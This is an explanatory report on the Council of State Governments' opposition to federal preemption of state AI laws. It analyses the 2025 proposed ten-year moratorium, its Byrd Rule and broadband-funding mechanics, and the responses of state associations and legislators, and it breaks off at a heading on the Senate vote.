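# The Council of State Governments on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

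## What the Council of State Governments is, and its view of preemption before AI

The Council of State Governments (CSG) is a nonpartisan association that serves all three branches of US state government. It opposes federal preemption of state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), in which federal law displaces state law. In a letter to congressional leaders dated June 26, 2025 (the June letter), CSG and five other state and local associations opposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, and opposed making federal money depend on compliance. They also urged Congress to resist "any future attempts to preempt" state and local AI policy. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers published the letter (NASCIO, 2025).

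Six months later, CSG and four other associations responded to President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025; "the December statement"), they criticized the order but also asked for a "strong, unified framework," with an Intergovernmental AI Working Group to bring state experience into national policy.

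The two requests are hard to reconcile, because the June letter makes no exception that would let Congress preempt state AI law, while a unified national framework would probably displace at least some of it. CSG already had a general rule on preemption, adopted in 2016, which does include an exception.

### An association of state governments

Henry Toll, a former Colorado state senator, built the Council of State Governments (CSG) out of a smaller group for legislators. He thought harmony among the states, and between the states and Washington, required executive officials as well as legislators. *Forward!* (2021), CSG's strategic plan, dates the founding to the evening of October 22, 1933, when about a dozen people met in a Harrisburg hotel and adopted articles Toll had drafted. They changed only the name he had proposed, the League of State Governments, because some board members wanted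 no association with the League of Nations.

CSG is a dues-based organization whose members are the states themselves. Norris (2017), testifying to Congress for CSG in *Statement from Tennessee Senate Majority Leader Mark Norris*, counted 56 member states and territories. He listed a headquarters in Lexington, Kentucky, a Washington office for federal and international affairs, and regional offices in Atlanta, Chicago, New York and Sacramento. According to the Maryland State Archives, membership includes every elected and appointed state official. The 2026 officers come from both parties. Hawaii's Democratic governor, Joshua Green, is president, and Tennessee's Republican House speaker, Cameron Sexton, is chair-elect. Not every state pays dues, and nonparticipation by some states appears in the 2021 plan as a recurring worry. CSG's claim to represent all fifty states therefore describes its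 membership and does not mean that all fifty governments have agreed to a given letter.

In its 2021 plan, CSG denied being "an advocacy organization," but a few pages later it said "we advocate for the interests of the states" before all three branches of the federal government. These statements are consistent if CSG is neutral between the parties but sides with state governments as institutions. Its position on AI is likewise mainly about who should set policy, so a Republican legislator who dislikes Colorado's AI law and a Democratic one who admires it can both support CSG's position.

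### Who speaks for CSG

Several bodies make policy at CSG. The Leadership Council, which adopted the 2016 principles, was created through a 2012 revision of CSG's articles. By 2021 its members included a governor, judges, an attorney general and legislators from both parties. The Intergovernmental Affairs Committee sets the agenda on federal-state relations and watches Congress and the administration. *Partners in Government*, a 2021 article in CSG's magazine, called the committee CSG's "primary policy body." The committee includes state officials from all branches and members of CSG Associates, a program through which companies, nonprofits and trade associations take part. A separate Legal Task Force of twelve officials, three from each region, decides by majority vote whether CSG will join a friend-of-the-court brief.

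The national chair presides over the Leadership Council and the Executive Committee. In its guide to officers' duties, the Council of State Governments (2023) also makes the chair responsible for carrying out resolutions the membership has approved and for representing the governing bodies' views in correspondence. But members and staff told planners in 2021 that it was not always clear who was in charge of policy recommendations, so the plan proposed an "authorization tree."

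David Adkins, CSG's executive director, signed the June letter, which cites no resolution or vote. This is not irregular, since the chief executives of the other five associations also signed on their behalf. But it makes the letter weaker evidence of what state officials collectively decided than a text that the Leadership Council adopted under its own name.

Two better-known associations grew partly out of CSG. From 1938, CSG provided the staff for the national Governors' Conference. In 1975 the governors set up their own headquarters in Washington as the National Governors Association (NGA). That same year, CSG's National Legislative Conference merged with two other groups to form the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NGA represents governors and NCSL represents legislatures, while CSG covers both as well as the courts.

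Their procedures also differ. Under the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Executive Committee Rules of Procedure*, any legislator may file a policy directive or resolution for the annual business meeting. The National Governors Association delegates more. Its *NGA Committees, Task Forces & Council of Governors* gives a nine-member Executive Committee general authority over all policy issues. The *NCSL Bylaws* preserve the National Conference of State Legislatures' old tie to CSG by reserving five seats for CSG on the conference's executive committee.

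CSG, NCSL and NGA belong to the "Big Seven," the main national associations of state and local government. The other four are the National Association of Counties, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors and the International City/County Management Association. Their leaders met in Oklahoma City in spring 2026 for a summit on federalism, as the National Governors Association's *NGA in Focus* (2026) reported.

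### What federal preemption is

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," so federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can preempt state law only in fields where the Constitution gives it power, but its power to regulate interstate commerce is broad.

Finlayson, Hall and Lex (2001) distinguished two forms of preemption in *Preemptions in Federal Legislation in the 106th Congress*, a Congressional Budget Office paper. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on a subject, and a court only has to read the wording. In implied preemption, a court works without such wording. It either infers from other evidence, chiefly the legislative history, that Congress meant to occupy the whole field, or finds that the state and federal laws conflict. The Budget Office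 does not try to identify implied preemption in pending bills, because its existence often becomes clear only years after enactment.

Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. Pollution law includes both. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act as a floor because states may set stricter water standards. For exhaust from new cars, Congress barred states from setting their own standards, with a special exception for California. The political scientist Joseph Zimmerman, in Federalism in America's *Preemption*, traced this preemption to lobbying by carmakers, who feared having to build a different engine or exhaust system for each state.

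Congress can also influence state policy by offering grants on the condition that a state adopt or drop a certain law. A state that refuses loses the grant but keeps its law, so the law has not been legally displaced. Finlayson and colleagues noted that state and local officials often call such conditions preemption anyway, and gave the example of juvenile justice grants that required states to try certain juveniles as adults. The officials have a point in practice, because a state that depends on the grant may have no real choice. Preemption and grant conditions still face different legal tests, and the June letter opposed both.

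### The 2016 Statement of Principles

CSG began work on a general position in 2013, when its Focus on Federalism Task Force first met. In *Seeking 'A More Perfect Union'*, Ginn (2013) described a two-year effort to find ways to repair relations between the states and the federal government. CSG's Leadership Council adopted the resulting two-page *Statement of Principles on Federalism* on May 14, 2016.

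CSG wrote that preemption "should be the exception rather than the rule." It accepted preemption as legitimate "when the national interest is at risk," but asked the federal government to use it sparingly and to avoid it in traditional areas of state responsibility, such as education and criminal justice. The Supreme Court applies a similar presumption, that Congress did not mean to override the states' historic powers unless that purpose is clear. CSG also asked federal bodies not to preempt state revenue systems, directly or indirectly. Most of its remaining principles concern money and consultation. CSG opposed unfunded mandates (federal duties imposed without the funds to carry them out) and asked for looser grant rules when federal funding falls and a state voice in trade negotiations.

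CSG reported 29 preemption statutes before 1900 and more than 500 since to show that the exception had become the rule. Zimmerman also found 29 by 1900, and the encyclopedia entry's figures for later periods add up to 463 between 1900 and 2003, which makes "more than 500" by 2016 plausible. The publisher of a later Zimmerman book, *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes*, puts the total above 700.

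The count is hard to interpret because it combines federal minimum standards with outright bans on state regulation, and many of the recent statutes only amend earlier ones. States also didn't resist every statute. Zimmerman described cases in which they had failed to solve a problem among themselves and welcomed federal action. In one, truck drivers who lost a license in one state kept driving on a license from another, a practice Congress ended in 1986.

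AI fits awkwardly into the 2016 scheme because CSG sorted laws by field, and AI is used in most fields. A state law on software used in sentencing or in classrooms falls within the areas that CSG wanted Washington to leave alone. A state law on how a developer must test a model sold in all fifty states has a weaker claim to be left alone, because its effects reach far beyond the state's borders. The case for preempting that kind of law depends on "the national interest," but CSG did not define the phrase or say who should judge when it applies. A supporter of preemption could accept the whole statement and still argue that global competitiveness puts the national interest at risk.

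CSG also did not say whether it would accept a federal floor more readily than a ceiling. It did not consider a law that removes state rules for a fixed period without replacing them with a federal rule. It also did not address grants that Congress uses as leverage over unrelated state laws; its principle on grants concerns relief from paperwork and spending requirements. The June letter therefore goes further than the principles on funding conditions.

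In 2000, as Zimmerman recounted, Congress decided that digital signatures, a technology that crosses state lines, needed one national rule, and it preempted the laws of 44 states. It spared any state law that adopted a uniform act drafted the year before by a national conference of state law commissioners, so states could keep control of the subject if they agreed on a text. CSG's National Center for Interstate Compacts helps states draft binding agreements with one another. The 2016 statement does not mention this option, but the 2021 plan made multistate solutions "without federal involvement" a goal. Such agreements are a serious but incomplete answer to the argument that only Congress can supply uniformity, because a compact binds only the states that join it.

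### The 2017 testimony

On June 22, 2017, Norris, who had been CSG's national chair in 2014 and had helped start the federalism initiative, testified before the House Speaker's Task Force on Intergovernmental Affairs. Norris listed "avoiding pre-emption" first among CSG's principles but didn't argue for it separately. Most of the testimony was about federal regulation. Norris said that agencies wrote most of their rules with little or no state input, often skipped the cost analysis that the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires, and left part-time legislators with more paperwork than they could answer, but gave no figures to support these claims. Norris called for a better process that treated states as "true partners in our federal system, and not just another stakeholder."

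Norris also cited with approval a letter in which sixteen state attorneys general had urged the president to curb federal regulatory overreach. In 2017, then, CSG's defense of the states went along with a case for less regulation. In the AI dispute, defending the states means defending their ability to regulate, which the federal proposals would block. CSG has applied the same principle in both cases, which is some evidence that it is sincere, but the principle now attracts different allies. Its request for consultation has changed least, since the working group that CSG and its partners proposed in the December statement is the kind of standing channel between governments that Norris had asked for.

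### Whether the principles still stand

CSG does not appear to have renewed or replaced the 2016 statement. It has no expiry date, whereas resolutions of CSG's eastern region lapse three years after adoption, according to the Council of State Governments Eastern Regional Conference's *Current Resolutions*. CSG West, the western regional office, still lists the statement among its federalism documents, along with 2018 recommendations on how Congress should consult states. But the newest item on that list dates from 2019, so the listing is weak evidence of how much influence the principles have today.

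Other associations have moved away from the national-interest test. The Kiowa County Press' *Respect states' rights, new bipartisan group of legislative leaders tells feds* reported that a bipartisan group of legislative leaders issued a declaration in December 2025 that would allow preemption only where a state law directly conflicts with the Constitution or where states cannot deal with the issue effectively. This test of what states can do is tighter, although someone who thinks fifty AI laws are unworkable could still argue that AI preemption meets it.

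The National Governors Association's *Principles of Federalism*, revised in September 2026, says in nearly the same words as CSG that preemption should be the exception rather than the rule, and keeps an exception for the national interest. It adds that only an act of Congress may preempt state law, that Congress must state its intent clearly, and that states with stricter standards should be able to keep enforcing them. It accepts conditions on federal funds only if they are written in statute, unambiguous, related to the program's purpose and proportionate. It also names artificial intelligence as an emerging area of conflict between the states and the federal government.

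CSG has no general text of comparable detail. It could take up the subject at its annual national conference, scheduled for December 3 to 6, 2026 (Council of State Governments, *2026 CSG National Conference in Anaheim, California*).

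## The proposed ten-year moratorium and the arguments over it, May and June 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a kind of preemption that CSG's 2016 principles had not addressed, as part of a tax and spending bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on June 3 that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

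### What the House clause covered

The proposed text in the Congressional Record (2025) would bar states and their political subdivisions, for ten years, from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

The term "political subdivision" would have extended the moratorium to counties and cities. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed examples of the laws at risk. They included bans on rent-setting software in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, and laws on how state agencies buy and use commercial AI, such as a Maryland act that requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. The moratorium would therefore have limited how states run their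 own offices as well as how they regulate companies.

The ban would have applied only to enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, though Cantwell thought few would bother. She also believed it would stop private lawsuits, such as those some states let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes bring. This is less certain, because the clause barred enforcement only by states and their subdivisions, and these victims sue as private parties.

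The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making." An insurance rating based on ordinary statistics can fit that description. Steve Elkins, the Democratic legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the moratorium would probably preempt his law's rules on profiling, although they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who also opposed the moratorium, expected state privacy laws to remain in force.

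The clause excepted laws that met three conditions:

- The law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be to ease the use of AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement in a way that helps its adoption.
- The law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed them or a general law applied them equally to other systems with comparable functions.
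- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

A separate exception, which the IAPP reported as a late addition in the House, preserved any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

### Colorado's AI Act and a consumer-fraud statute

In June 2025, Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, such as recruitment software unfairly rejecting applicants of one race. The Act regulated AI systems by name, so it would have fallen within the ban. It would have failed the first condition for an exception because its main purpose was to protect consumers, and the second because it placed a duty on AI that other software doing the same job did not bear. The criminal exception would not have applied because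 the Act's penalties were civil. Colorado could have kept the Act on its books but could not have enforced it until 2035.

Read literally, the House text could have blocked a state from suing a company that used a chatbot to sell worthless investments, even under a statute that forbids deceiving consumers by any means. The text joined its three conditions for exempting a law with "and," so a law had to meet all three. One condition was that the law's primary purpose be to ease the use of AI, and no fraud statute has that purpose. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, supported the moratorium and thought such a suit could go ahead. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025) described the conditions as alternatives, any one of which would exempt a law.

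The state's better argument would have been that a fraud statute does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. Courts would probably have agreed, given their presumption against preemption, but defendants could have used the wording to argue otherwise.

### Why the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. They put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly non-budgetary from such bills, and waiving it takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies.

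Two of the rule's six tests mattered most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, although a change in the "terms and conditions" of spending can pass. It also fails if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other components.

The House had paired its moratorium with $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, according to the full section reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee, defended the ban as a way "to protect the integrity of this project," the IAPP reported. That link was weak, since Colorado's rules on hiring software have little bearing on how the Commerce Department replaces its computers. Frazier and Thierer described another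 argument, that a uniform national market would raise growth and therefore tax revenue. But almost any deregulation could satisfy the Byrd Rule on that reasoning, so the rule would exclude very little.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion grant program created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, and let states spend grants on AI infrastructure too. States that enforced AI laws could not receive the money. Eligibility criteria usually count as "terms and conditions" of spending, so tying the moratorium to the grants gave it a better chance under the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech likewise wrote that the approach changed because the House's blanket ban would likely have violated the rule.

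The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the June 5 version was more than a funding condition. The text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), supports this argument. One subsection withheld money from states that broke the moratorium, but the next forbade enforcement whether or not a state took any money. This version also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties.

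The parliamentarian nevertheless ruled that the proposal complied with the Byrd Rule, a decision announced on June 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). On June 25 Cruz published revised text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause." A one-page summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the moratorium as voluntary, binding only states that chose to take part of the new $500 million.

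### $500 million or $42 billion

Cantwell replied that the revised text still put the whole BEAD program at risk. Cruz's office told a reporter that the government had already legally committed all the earlier BEAD money to states, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new sum. Both positions appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

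In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell described two ways the condition could affect the older money. States had not yet passed their grants on to the internet providers that would build the networks, and she argued that the condition would freeze those payments. The text also let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, take back money from states that did not comply and award it again with the condition attached. She gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring certain businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

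Outside lawyers supported her second argument more than her first. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that a court would most likely read the text as affecting all $42.45 billion. LawAI accepted that the ban on new payments covered only money made available after the bill became law, but found that the power to take money back "clearly and unambiguously" covered the older grants. Using that power was optional, so a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked its grant but not necessarily lost it. The risk was still serious, because the decision would have fallen to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised the bill for ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws." Tech Policy Press pointed out that the drafters could easily have limited the text to the new $500 million.

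On June 26, senators said the parliamentarian had reopened her review of the moratorium and wanted the text rewritten, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). The next day she approved it on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz called the issue settled, but Cantwell disagreed, and they were still arguing over a newer draft on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

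If Cruz was right that the condition applied only to the new money, the moratorium would probably have achieved much less than its supporters wanted. The bill set aside $25 million of that money for negotiating contracts. Splitting the rest equally among fifty states would have given each about $9.5 million, which California or New York could easily have refused. The condition was likely to produce national uniformity only if it also put the older grants at risk, in which case states' acceptance would have been hard to call voluntary.

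### The case for a moratorium, and the replies

Supporters mainly argued that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of AI rules. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican senator, said that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce (Fortune, 2025). Frazier and Thierer noted that US lawmakers, mostly in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025. They cited pending bills in New York and Illinois that would each have imposed separate reporting and audit requirements on AI developers. *Preempting Fragmentation* (National Law Review, 2025) added that such laws would be hard to repeal because auditors who gained work from them would lobby to keep them.

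The number of bills overstates the problem, since many never become law. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, said that legislators were already working together to keep state laws similar. The moratorium also would not have created a national standard. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned of a "regulatory vacuum" across several areas of technology policy. Tom Kemp, who headed California's privacy agency, wanted a high federal minimum standard that states could exceed. That would protect people nationwide, but companies would still face rules that vary by state.

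Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave a vacuum, because general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI. They also cited earlier laws that preempted states without adding new regulation, including airline deregulation in 1978 and limits on internet taxes in 1998. Their answer is good for harms that general law already covers, such as fraud, but weaker for duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as Colorado's risk assessments. The airline example is also imperfect, because Congress deregulated fares and routes while a federal agency continued to regulate safety.

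Supporters also warned about costs to small firms. In a letter published by the U.S. Black Chambers (2025) on June 27, seven business groups cited an estimate that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They said costs would grow "exponentially" if other states passed their own laws. But the estimate was for a draft that California later softened, and costs would multiply only if each state required different work, which experience with privacy law suggests might not happen. Walke said most companies could already comply with state privacy laws, and Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of them "manageable" because the laws share concepts. Rossen did not expect the same of AI laws, and thought separate state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging."

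Cruz's committee put competition with China first among its arguments. It warned that without action by Congress the United States was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" in AI, but its summary included no estimate of how much state laws slowed American developers. Opponents mostly answered by pointing to harms at home that a lead over China would not prevent. State legislators cited deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

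Finally, supporters said Congress needed time. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium a stopgap and wanted Congress to act "before the states get too far ahead." The Consumer Technology Association, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, said it would give Congress time to write a national framework. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who had worked on his state's AI law, replied that Congress was "still quite a ways away" from a law that would protect Texans. Ten years is long for a temporary measure, and the text neither required Congress to act nor shortened the moratorium if it did. Supporters also disagreed about whether a federal law was urgent, and the National Law Review essay called the lack of one "a feature, not a bug."

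### What other state officials did

Most of the state officials who signed joint letters about the moratorium opposed it. But Frazier and Thierer counted Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, among its supporters, even though it would have stopped his state's AI Act.

NCSL, the legislatures' association, wrote to the House committee first. In a May 14 release, NCSL (2025) called the moratorium an overreach into state authority and argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" because AI's effects keep changing. It counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states that year. Two days later, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress, calling the proposal "irresponsible" and "sweeping and wholly destructive." Attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so the moratorium would have directly affected their work.

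On June 3, a group of 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter opposing the moratorium. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the group, which included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They wrote that they regularly heard from constituents about online harms, and that states were "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies." They also wanted states to keep experimenting while nobody yet knew which rules worked best. The nearly even party split is good evidence that opposition was bipartisan, but the letter is weaker evidence of what most state legislators thought, since the country has more than 7,000 of them.

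NCSL wrote again, this time to senators, after Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funding. In a June 24 release, it objected to both the moratorium and the BEAD funding condition, and asked Congress to work with state leaders "without coercion or federal overreach." NCSL's president, Wayne Harper, was a Republican state senator from Utah, the state Cantwell had used as an example. CSG and its partners sent their June letter on the 26th.

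The 17 Republican governors who spoke out on June 27 had the most to lose politically, because they supported the rest of the bill. The title of their statement, linked in Gundani's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), indicates that they praised the bill and urged Congress to let states protect citizens from the misuse of AI. A Republican senator could therefore vote against the moratorium and still support President Trump's main bill.

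## The letter CSG signed and the Senate vote, June 26 to July 1, 2025

The June letter was CSG's main action in the moratorium debate. David Adkins signed it for CSG, alongside the heads of the National Association of Counties, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), the US Conference of Mayors, the International City/County Management Association and the National League of Cities. They addressed it to the party leaders of both chambers and copied every member of Congress.

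### Who signed and who did not

Five of the Big Seven signed the letter; NCSL and NGA did not. In the text NASCIO (2025) published, the signatories said they represented the 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities. But four of the six associations represent local governments and NASCIO represents technology officials, so the claim to represent state governments as a whole depended mainly on CSG.

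NCSL campaigned separately and had a clearer mandate than CSG and its partners, which cited no decision by their members. In *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, Tabin (2025) told a Vermont House committee on May 21 that NCSL's opposition followed from an AI resolution its members had approved unanimously the previous August.

NGA does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium. Its chair at the time, Jared Polis of Colorado, supported the moratorium, while its vice chair, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, was one of the 17 Republican governors (2025) who asked Congress on June 27 to remove it. Those governors wrote as a party group and did not use NGA's name.

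CSG may have publicly opposed the moratorium before June 26. Tabin listed it among the groups that had already urged congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, but did not cite a document. CSG does not appear to have issued its own statement on the subject, so its position is documented in joint texts. These are good evidence of what CSG was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of which arguments it thought most important.

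### Overreach into state authority

The associations first argued that Congress would commit "significant overreach" by restricting states and localities from "enacting any policy or law" on AI for ten years.

This overstated the proposal. The House text barred only enforcement and contained exceptions, and a Senate draft, released the day before the letter, tied the ban to a grant. In its own notice of the letter, NASCIO more accurately described a moratorium on enforcement.

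The difference between banning enactment and banning enforcement would have meant little in practice, but it could have mattered in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private parties, which includes giving them a right to be free of certain state rules. A ban on enactment would have looked more like an order to legislatures, while a ban on enforcement was easier to defend as giving AI companies such a right, though the bill did not describe it that way. The associations made no constitutional argument, and "overreach" in their letter is best read as a political judgment that Congress should leave the subject to states.

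The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations took a different view in a June 9 letter to Senate leaders. They argued that companies build one product for the whole country and make it comply with the laws of the strictest states. If so, one state's regulation also limits other states' choices, because people in a state that chose not to regulate would get products shaped by another state's law. CSG and its co-signers did not discuss this problem. The Chamber's argument applies best to rules on how developers design a model. It is weak against rules on how a state agency buys software or how a city runs its traffic signals, which the moratorium could also have reached. CSG and its co-signers mentioned that their members already used AI in traffic systems, permitting and public safety, but they did not use these stronger examples to support their claim of overreach.

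### Ten years without federal rules

CSG and its partners also warned of "immeasurable negative consequences" from a ten-year pause, "particularly in the likely absence of federal statutes." They gave no examples of the harm. The Republican governors named some of the laws at stake, including Utah's disclosure law and an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people.

The prediction that Congress would not act was reasonable. Congress had recently passed a law on sexually explicit deepfakes, but it had passed no general AI law and had failed for years to pass an online privacy law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate on July 1 that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

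The length of the pause also made it riskier because AI was changing quickly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He warned in an op-ed that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds," a passage quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The warning carries some weight because Anthropic was among the companies that state laws would regulate.

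Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to Congress against the moratorium and gave an example of the harm it would do. New York legislators were considering a bill to prevent such deaths by requiring chatbot companies to give users a suicide hotline number when conversations turned to self-harm. The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of that requirement, and no federal law imposed a similar one.

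### The loss of tools to manage risk

The associations described state and local regulation as "highly measured and selective," and said the moratorium would remove "essential tools" for protecting residents. Reason, a libertarian magazine that regretted the moratorium's defeat, reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force. That is far fewer than the 1,000 bills the moratorium's supporters cited, which supports the word "selective," although many of those bills were still pending.

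Opponents sometimes exaggerated what the states would lose. Cantwell argued that Congress would override old robocall laws, such as a 1981 Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls. But a machine that dials numbers from a list and plays a recording does not clearly produce the score, classification or recommendation that the House definition of an automated decision system required. The associations made no claims about particular laws, so they avoided this kind of error but gave members of Congress little to check.

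### Rural areas and broadband money

Finally, the associations argued that tying federal funds to the moratorium would penalize communities, "particularly rural and underserved areas," that may depend on the money for telemedicine, distance learning and precision agriculture.

The strength of this argument depended on which money was at risk, which was still in dispute on the day of the letter. If the condition applied only to the new $500 million, a state that refused it would have missed out on new money but kept its existing broadband grant, leaving rural residents little worse off than before the bill. If the Commerce Department could also take back older BEAD grants, as LawAI concluded, the associations were right to be worried, because those grants were meant to connect places without high-speed internet.

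Even the smaller condition could have been unfair to some places, because a rural county could have lost money over a state AI law that only the legislature had the power to repeal. This explains why county and city associations objected to the condition as strongly as CSG did.

### "Any future attempts to preempt"

CSG and its partners ended the letter by asking Congress to remove the moratorium from the budget bill and to oppose "any future attempts to preempt" the ability of states and localities to make rules or policy on AI. The second request is hard to reconcile with CSG's 2016 principles, which accept preemption when the national interest is at risk.

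The wording allows a narrower reading, in which the associations objected only to laws that take away states' *ability* to make AI policy. That objection would not apply to a federal floor, since states could still enact stricter rules. Arguably, it also would not apply to a federal law that displaced only a few state rules on one narrow subject. On this reading, the letter and the principles are compatible.

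But the associations wrote "any," and the letter mentions no floor or exception. A member of Congress would reasonably have concluded that CSG opposed all preemption of state AI law. CSG could defend that position under its own principles by arguing that AI does not put the national interest at risk, but it could not know that this would hold for every future proposal. The most likely explanation is that six associations, five of which had not adopted CSG's principles, agreed on a simple demand during a fast-moving fight. The letter is still stricter than the principles, and CSG did not explain why.

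NCSL had taken a more careful position. Tabin told the Vermont committee that NCSL wanted federal law to set "a strong baseline of rights and safety protections" and let states add to it. That position opposes a moratorium just as firmly, and also shows Congress what kind of federal law states would accept.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

On June 29, three days after the letter, Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn, one of the moratorium's main Republican critics. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the link to broadband funding. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, read the revised text as putting only the new $500 million at risk. Cantwell argued that the Commerce Department could still pressure states into accepting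 that money and the moratorium by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

The deal also let states keep enforcing certain kinds of law, including those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it exempted only laws that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI systems in order to carry out the law's broader purpose. The text appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

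The test could have undone much of what Blackburn had won. A law against AI voice cloning deliberately burdens voice-cloning systems, so a company could have argued that the burden was disproportionate and that the exemption did not apply. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made this argument about child safety laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation made it about the ELVIS Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements. A state could have replied that a burden is not "undue" if the law cannot work without it, and some courts would have agreed. Cantwell went further, saying that states and parents would have to prove the burden was acceptable. The clause she quoted does not specify who must prove this.

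The uncertainty was also a problem for supporters of the moratorium, who wanted one national market, because courts would have had to decide state by state and law by law which burdens were undue. Andrews reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had warned that the result could be a different kind of patchwork. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who favored a moratorium, told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable" (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*).

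### Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99–1 vote

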